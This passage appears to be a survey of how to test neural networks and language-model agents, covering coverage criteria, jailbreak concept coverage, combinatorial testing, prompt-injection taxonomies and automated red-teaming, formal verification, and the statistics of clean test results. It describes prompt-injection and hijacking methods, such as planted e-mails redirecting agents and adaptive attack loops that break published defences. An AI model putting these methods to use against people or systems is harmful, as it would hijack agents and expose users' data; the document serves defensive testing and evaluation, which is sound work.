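Surprise coverage did better. The density version had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine pairs, including 0.91 or more on handwritten digits. It did poorly on the larger photograph collections, where the networks were less accurate, probably because the measure uses the network's prediction to choose which training examples to compare with. The results also depended heavily on the upper limit that the tester sets on surprise to exclude inputs unrelated to the task, and there is no guidance on where to set it. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to cut off the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations on handwritten digits fell from above 0.9 to between 0.08 and −0.23, and those for ResNet-20 fell from clearly positive to −0.83 or lower.

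In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues had already suggested why neuron criteria might fail in this way. They argued that adversarial examples occur almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse. A tester is therefore not much more likely to find a failure in a new region than in one already covered. In their view, the failures credited to high coverage came mostly from the adversarial search that the testing tools also ran.

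Two later studies examined coverage as a goal for generating tests. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified standard attack methods to also raise neuron coverage. The resulting test sets exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and were more biased towards particular answers. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison. They confirmed that methods guided by coverage found fewer defects than methods guided by gradients, which white-box attackers compute using the network's weights. Testers who have access to the activations, which coverage requires, usually have the weights too, so they can use the gradient-guided methods instead.

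Yang and colleagues did find one result in favour of coverage. Retraining a network on the failures that gradient methods found did not fix the failures that coverage-driven methods found. The two kinds of method therefore seem to find different defects, and a tester who uses only the stronger gradient methods may miss some.

A fair objection to the correlation studies is that engineers use line coverage to find code their tests have missed, not to count failures. A set of 1,000 adversarial images that all exploit one weakness has a very high share of failures but little variety, so a good coverage criterion should give it a low score. On this view, studies should test whether neuron criteria measure variety, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

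### Coverage and variety in language models

Ren and colleagues tested both uses on language models. Their main results are for BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. They compared seven criteria, some of which have settings such as a threshold, giving 11 variants and 33 combinations of variant and model.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the chosen threshold. On the same 5,000 texts, Llama-2's coverage was 96.6% with a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1% with a threshold of 0.75. For BERT, the lower threshold gave 100% coverage even before adversarial texts were added.

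To test whether the criteria respond to errors, Ren and colleagues altered each text with either harmless noise, which left the model's answer unchanged, or adversarial changes, which flipped it. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions had the same meaning. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" made no difference, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed its answer.

The adversarial texts raised coverage only slightly more than noisy texts did. One batch of adversarial texts raised boundary coverage for Llama-2 from 45.0% to 67.5%, but for models of its type the average gain was 22.1 percentage points from adversarial texts and 21.6 from noise. Across all the criteria, the adversarial texts added only 0.32% more than the noise, according to the abstract. (The results section also gives 0.28%, which is the figure its totals support.) Many of the small differences were statistically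 significant, so the criteria do contain a little information about errors, but too little to be of much use to a tester.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text, which may have weakened the signal unnecessarily. An adversarial change to one word may mainly affect the activations at that word, and averaging could obscure that effect. They propose that future criteria look inside the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which might recover some of the signal.

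The criteria did much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues took a set of varied texts and built less varied sets from many slightly altered copies of a few of them. If a criterion measures variety, it should rank the original set highest, even above a larger set of near-copies. The rankings were as expected in 26 of 33 combinations for classification tasks and, according to the published tables, in 18 of 22 for translation and summarising. In another experiment, they compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two. The criteria ranked these correctly in 30 of 33 combinations.

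This partly supports the objection to the correlation studies. A tester can use neuron criteria to distinguish a repetitive test set from a varied one, but counting the categories directly is simpler when the tester already has labels. Variety among ordinary texts is only loosely connected with security, because an attacker may need just one kind of input that the varied set lacks.

Ren and colleagues also ran a coverage-guided fuzzer, which started from 1,000 texts and made 10,000 altered ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words.

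| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper puts the benefit at 4.56% in its abstract and 3.35% in its introduction. The results match the abstract: the combined method reached 20.45% and random alteration 15.89%, a difference of 4.56 percentage points. In relative terms, the combined method found 29% more adversarial texts. With neuron coverage alone, the gain was 0.15 points, or 15 texts.

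Even the larger gain should be treated with some caution, because the guided fuzzer repeatedly altered its best texts while the random method worked from the original texts. Repeated alterations move a text further from the original, which could change the model's answer more often regardless of why the fuzzer kept the text. A random fuzzer that also built on its own output would have been a stricter comparison. Recording activations also takes computing time that the random method could have used for more attempts.

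All of these failures are wrong labels or poor translations caused by small changes in wording. Ren and colleagues leave prompt injection to future work and didn't study jailbreaks.

### Covering concepts instead of neurons

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, agree that neuron criteria suit language models badly, but conclude that researchers have been measuring coverage of the wrong thing. Most neurons in a language model have nothing to do with whether a request is harmful. A recipe and a poem activate different neurons, so adding them to a set of jailbreak tests raises coverage without testing anything relevant to safety. Wei and colleagues therefore measure coverage along a few directions that they associate with safety.

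Wei and colleagues start with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across categories such as violence, harassment and deception. They run each prompt through the model and record its hidden state, the list of activations at a given layer. (They use four middle layers and average the resulting scores.) They subtract the average hidden state from each one and apply principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the direction of most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They keep the first 64 directions.

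To score a new prompt *x*, they measure how far its hidden state *h*(*x*) lies along each direction *v*ⱼ from the average *μ*:

*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

RACC then computes six scores from these 64 numbers. Three are familiar criteria with directions in place of neurons:

- the share of directions that some prompt has activated above a threshold
- the share that have been among the two strongest for some prompt
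- the share of intensity levels that the prompts have reached.

The other three concern combinations. The pairwise score is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions that at least one prompt has activated together. For the remaining two, Wei and colleagues sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters. One counts the clusters that the tests fall into, and the other counts the clusters with a test unusually far from the centre.

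The design followed three principles: rewording a harmful prompt should not raise coverage, adding harmless prompts should not raise it, and adding prompts that successfully jailbreak the model should. These requirements are sensible and more specific than any that earlier researchers set for neuron coverage.

Wei and colleagues checked them on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5), using harmful prompts from two public collections, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompt to a base set. The table gives the average change in RACC's six scores and in five neuron-level criteria.

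| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Rewordings | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

The difference is clearest for harmless prompts, which raised the neuron criteria more than any other prompts did but hardly changed RACC. In another experiment, half of the candidate prompts were harmless or reworded, and each method was used to choose which half of the pool to keep. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts selected with RACC by the halfway point were useful. The figure for the neuron criteria was 25%, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from picking at random.

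The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. On ORBench, successful jailbreaks raised RACC more than they raised the neuron criteria, but on SorryBench they raised RACC less. Comparing jailbreaks with other harmful prompts is a fairer test. Jailbreaks raised RACC more than those prompts did in both collections, though the margin on SorryBench was under two percentage points.

One reason to expect this is that all of the calibration prompts are harmful, so the analysis finds the directions along which harmful prompts differ *from each other*. These directions largely correspond to topics. Wei and colleagues found that the leading ones represented deception, workplace harassment, sexual content and weapons. Nothing in the procedure separates a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic, or a jailbreak that works from one that fails. In their case study, the prompt that scored highest for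 activating pairs of directions was a question about how the model protects users' data from hackers.

RACC also has some of the older problems with scale. On Qwen, the base set scored 99% or more on two of the six measures before anyone added a jailbreak, because the default thresholds were too low for that model. Wei and colleagues describe how to derive the thresholds from the calibration prompts, but they report results for this only on Vicuna. They tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and RACC requires access to the model's hidden states.

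The number of calibration prompts matters most for security. Ten were too few, because on Vicuna successful jailbreaks then raised the score by 0.73%, while ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 1.71%. With 20, jailbreaks correctly raised the score more than ordinary harmful prompts did, and 100 separated the two more clearly.

The choice of topics had a larger effect than the number of prompts. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm at a time and compared test sets of equal size. A test set with one new category had a combined score 10.13% lower than a set that matched the calibration, and a set with two new categories scored 25.10% lower. As they argue, this is good evidence that RACC measures the concepts it was calibrated on. A team that chooses tests by their score will therefore favour the harms it has already listed. An attacker has no reason to keep to that list,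 and prompt injection may not look harmful. An e-mail that tells an agent to forward an invoice to a new address could read like any other office message, and RACC's second principle is to give such messages no credit.

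## Covering inputs and types of attack instead of neurons

A tester using a commercial chatbot usually can't see its activations, and so can't use neuron criteria or RACC. Even when the activations are visible, an uncovered neuron is hard to act on because nobody can say what kind of request would activate it. Criteria that divide up the inputs avoid both problems. If the tests don't include a French e-mail asking an agent to make a payment, the tester can write one.

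### Combinations of attributes

Suppose a team wants to test an office agent for prompt injection. It describes each attack by five attributes: the technique, the channel that carries the text to the agent, the language, the tool the attacker wants the agent to use, and the action the attacker wants it to take. With four values for each attribute, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each test requires running the agent on a full task and judging the result, so the team may not be able to run them all.

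Pairwise testing only requires every *pair* of values from different attributes to occur together in at least one test. Five attributes form ten pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers ten of them, so 16 tests are enough if no pair of values occurs twice. The grid below shows 16 such tests. Each cell is one test, and its three digits are the numbers of the language, the tool and the action.

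| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Technique 2 | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
| Technique 3 | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Technique 4 | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

The cell 412, for example, is an attack that uses technique 2 through channel 3, in language 4, with tool 1 and action 2.

Engineers call such a set a covering array. The general measure is *t*-way coverage, which *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a set:

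*t*-way coverage = (valid combinations of *t* values that appear in the tests) / (all valid combinations of *t* values)

The word "valid" excludes combinations that cannot occur, such as a payment made with a calendar.

If two particular values are enough to cause a failure, whatever the other three are, a set with 100% pairwise coverage will trigger it. The set may miss failures that require three or more particular values together.

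| Values that must coincide | Combinations | Share covered by the 16 tests | Fewest tests that cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 100% | 16 |
| 3 | 640 | 25% | 64 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 6.25% | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.6% | 1,024 |

Even for pairs, the guarantee is weaker for a language model than for ordinary software, because a value such as "French" or "e-mail" covers countless texts and each test uses only one. An agent that resists one text may obey another with the same five attributes.

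Kuhn and others at NIST have promoted combinatorial methods for machine learning. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, uses the example of self-driving cars, which must handle many combinations of lighting, weather, road markings and pedestrians. The project page calls existing statistical and structural coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many problems in autonomous systems. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) makes the more modest claim that combinatorial testing can add confidence.

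The same measure can also reveal gaps in data that a team already has. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues use it in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* to compare two data sets by the combinations they contain. A car's training images might include rainy scenes and night scenes but never rain at night, and counting the rainy images would not reveal the gap. Someone still has to decide where drizzle ends and rain begins, because the method needs a finite list of values for each attribute.

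### How well pairwise tests find failures

A few recent studies apply combinatorial testing to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) checked whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when the options were reordered. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six orders are enough for any three options to appear in every relative order. These six often exposed inconsistent answers, and for some questions at least half of them changed the model's answer. *STELLAR* (2026), a tool that searches for inputs on which language-model applications fail, uses four-way combinations as a baseline for its search. Full coverage was infeasible with its larger set of features.

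In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what pairwise coverage misses. They tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 1,500 questions. They altered the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typos, each at four strengths. They ran all 400 combinations for every question, so they knew which failures a smaller set of tests would have missed.

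Each of the two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under every alteration applied on its own. The models got 26% to 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of alterations, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests. In one example, a slight blur and a few misread characters were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from "Black" to "Brown".

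A covering array of 25 tests per question achieved 100% pairwise coverage, meaning it contained every pair of values, yet it found only 53–57% of the questions with a hidden failure. The same number of tests found more when they were chosen with some knowledge of likely failures. Running the 25 strongest combinations found 65–68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The covering arrays probably did worse because they must include many mild alterations. These tests used accidental distortions rather than attacks, and an attacker can search for the combinations that the array left out.

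TestifAI (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effect of three or four simultaneous alterations from tests of one or two. On five image and language classification tasks, its estimate of overall robustness was off by less than 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer runs of the model. This is useful for estimating average robustness, but a model that is robust on average can still fail on one combination of alterations that an attacker could exploit.

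### A learned map of the inputs

The attributes to list are less obvious for images. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, had a program learn them. It compresses each image to *d* numbers that capture its main features, and divides each number's range into *k* sections holding equal shares of the training data. Each combination of sections, one per number, is a cell, and coverage is the share of the *k*ᵈ cells that the tests reach. With two numbers and ten sections for each, there are 100 cells, and 100% coverage means at least one test image in every cell.

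This map stays the same when developers retrain the classifier, whereas they have to measure neuron coverage again. In experiments with nine models, test sets chosen with the map resembled the expected inputs more closely than those chosen with neuron criteria, and were almost as good at finding failures. But a map based on ten numbers instead of two would have ten billion cells. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a later method that uses covering arrays to choose which cells to test.

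The larger problem for security is that an adversarial example looks almost the same as the original image, so it will often fall in a cell that the original has already covered. Byun and his co-authors limit their claims to ordinary performance, and compare the difference between testing ordinary performance and testing security to the difference between functional testing and penetration testing.

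### Covering types of attack

Testers of AI agents have begun to count attack types directly. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for prompt injection, describes each attack by its consequence, its method and the environment in which the agent works. A combination of the three counts as covered only once an attack of that kind has succeeded. One of the system's attacking models covered 96 different combinations.

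*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) applies the same rule to PIAtlas, a published taxonomy that sorts prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. PIAtlas has six classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

technique coverage = (techniques with at least one successful attack) / (techniques in the taxonomy)

This measure differs from coverage in the usual sense because a score of 100% means that every known technique has broken the system at least once, not that testing is complete and the system is fine. A low score may mean that the system is robust or that the attacker is weak, so testers also need to know how hard the attacker tried each technique.

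For each test scenario, AutoPI uses a language model to write one attack for every sub-technique. The model then revises failed attacks using a judge model's explanation of why they failed. Damianakis and Psounis tested AutoPI against the open model Qwen3.6-35B on 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents. They compared it with methods designed only for a high attack success rate, measured here as the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack.

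| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill (trained beforehand) | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner (trained beforehand) | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying the whole taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

The most successful attacker used a narrow range of techniques. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar trade-off between success and variety in ASPIRE. A search that kept improving what already worked broke 45.5% of scenarios but found 24 different triples, while one that kept trying new things broke 40.0% and found 81.

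The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same taxonomy used to score them. With 98 successful attacks from each system, its lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. Damianakis and Psounis also measured variety without the taxonomy, by comparing numerical representations of the attack texts. On this measure, PIMiner did as well as AutoPI or better over the full set of scenarios, but AutoPI led on those that the benchmark's own fixed attack had not broken.

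Variety matters because a system is only as secure as its weakest point. Let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which an agent withstands the best attacker limited to class *c*. If a test set covers only some classes, then

lowest *R* among the tested classes ≥ lowest *R* among all classes

so leaving classes out can only make the agent look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to keep to one technique, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique but evidently had not made the most of it.

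Narrow attack sets also weaken the defences that developers build from them. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers trained a model to resist generated attacks that mostly followed two templates. Attacks from an unfamiliar family then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

### Attacks missing from the list

Like RACC's calibration prompts, a taxonomy covers only what someone has already listed. A newly invented technique isn't counted in the total, so a test suite can reach 100% coverage without testing it.

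AutoPI takes its taxonomy of attack techniques as an input, so testers can keep the list up to date without changing the program. Adding known attacks helps considerably, because many attackers copy techniques that have already been used, but it doesn't protect the first victim of a new one.

PIAtlas sorts attacks into six classes, which correspond to steps in a simplified account of how a model handles text: reading it, attributing it to a source, recognising an instruction, weighing reasons to comply, judging the situation and choosing a form of response. A new attack presumably has to interfere with one of these steps, so it should fit an existing class even if PIAtlas doesn't list its technique. But the steps are a convenient abstraction and haven't been established as a description of what happens inside the network. Testing one technique also gives little evidence about others in the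 same class.

A third answer is to reward the attacker for novelty. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 is rewarded for finding new ways to manipulate the model, not new wordings of old ones. This can find attacks that aren't on any list. However, Google hasn't published the categories or a coverage figure, and without a list of attacks to measure against, it is hard to say what share the system has covered.

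Testing can also miss known techniques. Three techniques never worked in AutoPI's full sweep but worked for one of its rivals. That may be partly because AutoPI moves on after its first success in each scenario, so it never reaches some techniques. It also uses one sub-technique per attack, whereas the typical hand-written attack combines three techniques. There are 5,984 ways to choose three techniques out of 34, so covering arrays are needed again. AutoPI's search also excludes images, audio, the choice of where to place the attack, and character strings found by mathematical optimisation.

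### Proof over a whole region

All of these criteria let one test stand in for many inputs without evidence that the others behave the same way. Formal verification supplies that evidence by proving a property for every input in a region. The usual property is local robustness. A network *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, within a distance *δ*, if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *δ*

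where the double bars measure the distance between two inputs, for example the largest change to any pixel.

For the two-neuron payment filter, which blocks a payment when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 0.05, an engineer can use interval arithmetic to construct such a proof for every *x* from 0.8 to 0.9. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the calculation instead of a single number.

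| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| *x* − 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *h*₁ | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 − *x* | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 0 |
| *h*₁ + *h*₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The sum is at least 0.3, so the filter blocks every payment in the range and no attacker can find an exception. By the definition, the filter is locally robust at 0.85 within a distance of 0.05. If the engineer tries the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest possible sum is zero, so the proof fails. This is the correct result because the filter has a gap in that range.

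Sometimes a proof fails even though the property is true. Suppose the engineer wants to show that the sum never exceeds 0.25 for any *x* from 0.3 to 0.6. The true maximum is 0.2. Interval arithmetic bounds *h*₁ by 0.1 and *h*₂ by 0.2, then adds them to get 0.3, which is too high to prove the property. Like neuron coverage, it treats each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for the two never being on together.

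The remedy is to split the problem at 0.5. Below that, *h*₁ is zero and the sum is at most 0.2. Above it, *h*₂ is zero and the sum is at most 0.1, so the property holds in both cases. But each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 1,000 such neurons could require up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Verification programs avoid most of the splitting in practice, though not reliably. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of networks with this kind of neuron is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

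### What a proof leaves out

The proof is easy for the single neuron that recognised a seven, which had 784 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a total of 10. If no pixel changes by more than one grey level, the total can fall by at most 7.84, so the answer stays "seven". This covers about 10³⁷⁴ images, far more than anyone could test. If pixels can change by two grey levels, the total can fall by 15.68, which is enough for an attack to succeed.

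Those 10³⁷⁴ images are only about one in 10¹⁵¹⁴ of all images of that size. The proof does not apply to a different photograph, or to the same seven rotated by a few degrees. It also shows only that the answer stays the same. The answer can still be wrong, since a classifier that calls every image a seven is perfectly robust.

Language models add a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. Verification requires a defined region of inputs and a precise property of the output. For a photograph, the region can be every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most a few grey levels. Text is harder, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. For a text classifier, an engineer could list acceptable synonyms for each word and try to prove that no substitution changes the label. For a chatbot, the property would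 be something like "the reply contains no harmful text", and nobody has a formula for harmful text that a verifier could use. Written policies can define harmful text more precisely, but applying them still takes judgment.

### Stopping criteria in ETSI TR 104 066

The European standards body ETSI has tried to turn these ideas into guidance. Its technical report TR 104 066, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), describes attack methods, coverage criteria and test oracles for machine-learning components. It gives the formulas for neuron coverage and several of its successors but does not recommend a score at which to stop testing. ETSI cites work by Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who found limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and says that coverage is not enough when the aim is to make a network more robust through testing and retraining.

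Its stopping criteria measure robustness instead:

- The Lipschitz constant is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For the digit neuron it is 7.84 per grey level, which is why a total of 10 survives one grey level but not two. In a network with many layers, engineers can multiply the layers' constants, but the result may greatly overstate how sensitive the network is.
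- The CLEVER score estimates, for one input, how large a change must be before the label can change. It doesn't depend on any particular attack.
- Local robustness asks for the distance around one input within which the label stays the same.
- Global robustness asks for a distance that works for every valid input.

The ETSI report sets no targets, so a team has to choose its own before testing, such as a minimum distance. The most informative criteria are also the hardest to apply to large networks. ETSI warns that the Lipschitz constant may be infeasible to compute, and that global robustness may be infeasible for large networks.

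The report's formula for neuron coverage counts a neuron only if *every* test activates it, but the measure is meant to count a neuron if at least one test does. Taken literally, the formula would give the payment filter's tests at 0 and 1 a score of zero, and adding tests could never raise the score.

The report covers only the machine-learning component, not its integration with the rest of a system, where much of the risk from agents arises. It has no clause on jailbreaks or prompt injection. The July 2024 version appears to be the only edition so far. ETSI has since published related documents, including *Methods for Testing and Specification (MTS); AI Testing* (2025), a report on test methods for systems based on machine learning, and EN 304 223, a standard that ETSI (2026) announced in January as setting baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

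## What a clean test result shows against an attacker

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. He still advised against using prompt-injectable systems where an attack could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts gave "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach.

People draw three different conclusions from a result like this, often without separating them:

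- Nobody found a failure in this test.
- Failures are rare in ordinary use.
- An attacker can't find a failure.

A clean test record shows that the testers found no failures. If they chose the trials properly, they can also use it to estimate how rare failures are in ordinary use. But no calculation from this record can show that an attacker could not find a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same probability *p* of a violation, meaning an output or action that the policy forbids, and that the trials are independent. The probability that *n* trials all come out clean is

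(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Testers conventionally look for the rate at which the run would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no violation, the violation rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

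| Rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not how likely this particular bound is to be correct. If the true violation rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 trials would all come out clean at most 5% of the time. If one violation turns up in *n* trials, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials. The bound covers only violations that the test oracle recognises, so if a judge model misses half of all violations, the bound on the true rate doubles.

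A short test with no successful attacks proves very little. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for AI agent security, includes 21 scenarios in which a baseline attacker made 50 attempts per scenario against a small open model. The attacker never succeeded in three scenarios, which puts its success rate in each of them below about 6%. In seven others, it succeeded against the same model more than 70% of the time.

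Even a low violation rate can mean many failures. An agent that reads a million messages a day with a violation rate of 0.1% commits 1,000 violations daily, yet a set of 3,000 tests would find none about one time in 20.

### What the trials have to resemble

The rule of three bounds the failure rate among inputs like those in the test. To apply it to ordinary use, a tester needs a random sample of ordinary use, but Goldman and Tsotsos argue that test sets for image classifiers are almost never random samples. The people who build these sets usually choose some categories, then fill each with whatever images are easy to find. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it has a poor record compared with random sampling. A larger set collected in the same way has the same bias.

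Goldman and Tsotsos cite evidence that the problem occurs in practice. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two standard image collections using the original procedures, classifiers did much worse on the new images. Goldman and Tsotsos allow some exceptions, including the case of a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes for a year. If next year's X-rays resemble this year's, the collection can serve as a random sample, but only for that hospital.

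Similarly, a company that runs a chatbot can sample conversations at random from its own traffic and fairly estimate how often ordinary users see a violation. A team that writes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals has something much closer to 30 trials, and the rule of three would then give a bound of about 10%.

### Forecasting rare failures

Three million trials is a lot when each one is a full run of an agent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from far fewer trials. They estimate each query's probability of producing a bad answer, rather than recording only whether the model's answer was bad. A query that produces a bad answer once in 10,000 tries will nearly always look clean in a single trial, but its estimated probability still adds information to the forecast.

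The largest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can fit a curve to a small sample and extend it. They used this method to predict several undesirable behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

This improves on counting violations, but the extrapolation assumes that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones. A new jailbreak that spreads online changes the source, and the old curve doesn't reflect that change.

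### When the attacker can try again

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

At *p* = 0.001, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of success with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The rule of three comes from the same equation. Although 3,000 clean trials put the rate below 0.1%, it could still be just under that, which would give an attacker with 3,000 attempts of the same kind about a 95% chance of success. Limiting an attacker with 1,000 attempts to a 1% chance requires a rate of about one in 100,000, which takes roughly 300,000 clean trials to support.

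The formula can also overestimate an attacker's success. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports repeated attempts to hijack an agent into five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or e-mailing out a user's files. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25, whereas the formula gives practically 100% for *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25.

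The discrepancy arises because attacks succeed more often on some tasks than on others. If they always succeed on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average success rate is 80% however many times the attacker tries. When success rates differ between scenarios, putting their average into the formula overstates how many scenarios will eventually see a successful attack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives figures with the same pattern. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases, although the formula predicts 38%.

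Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly and report each task separately. An attacker can pick the easiest task, and CAISI notes that the tasks also vary greatly in how much harm they cause. An average success rate gives an innocuous e-mail to a stranger the same weight as a stolen set of files.

Real attackers face limits on how many times they can try an attack. Damianakis and Psounis note that each failed attempt is another chance to be caught, and an operator can block an account after a few failures. But an attacker can avoid these limits by preparing the attack on another model. Cox and Bunzel therefore advise testers of image classifiers to include attacks prepared this way, using at least one substitute model that closely resembles the target and one that doesn't.

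### Why a low rate does not stop a search

Both formulas apply only when inputs are drawn from a fixed source. An attacker instead searches for inputs that make the network fail, which can produce very different results.

For the single neuron that recognised a seven, random changes of three grey levels per pixel cause a failure less than once in 10³⁰ trials. A billion trials without a failure would correctly put the failure rate under such changes below three in a billion, but an attacker who knows the weights still succeeds on the first attempt. The formula for repeated attempts can't correct for this, because the attacker's *p* is 1.

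Attackers of language models usually can't calculate a working attack so neatly, but they can learn from the results of their attempts. CAISI measured how much this matters by testing an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The model had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking environments.

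Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some defences added instructions to the prompt, others retrained the model on known attacks, and others used a second model as a filter or relied on a secret check.

Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that work in a loop. A program generates a text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to generate better ones. This resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, but the program keeps texts that come closer to a violation rather than inputs that reach new code. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand.

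Attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against two defences that changed the prompt, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model retrained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still let 71% of attacks through. One defence with a secret check failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

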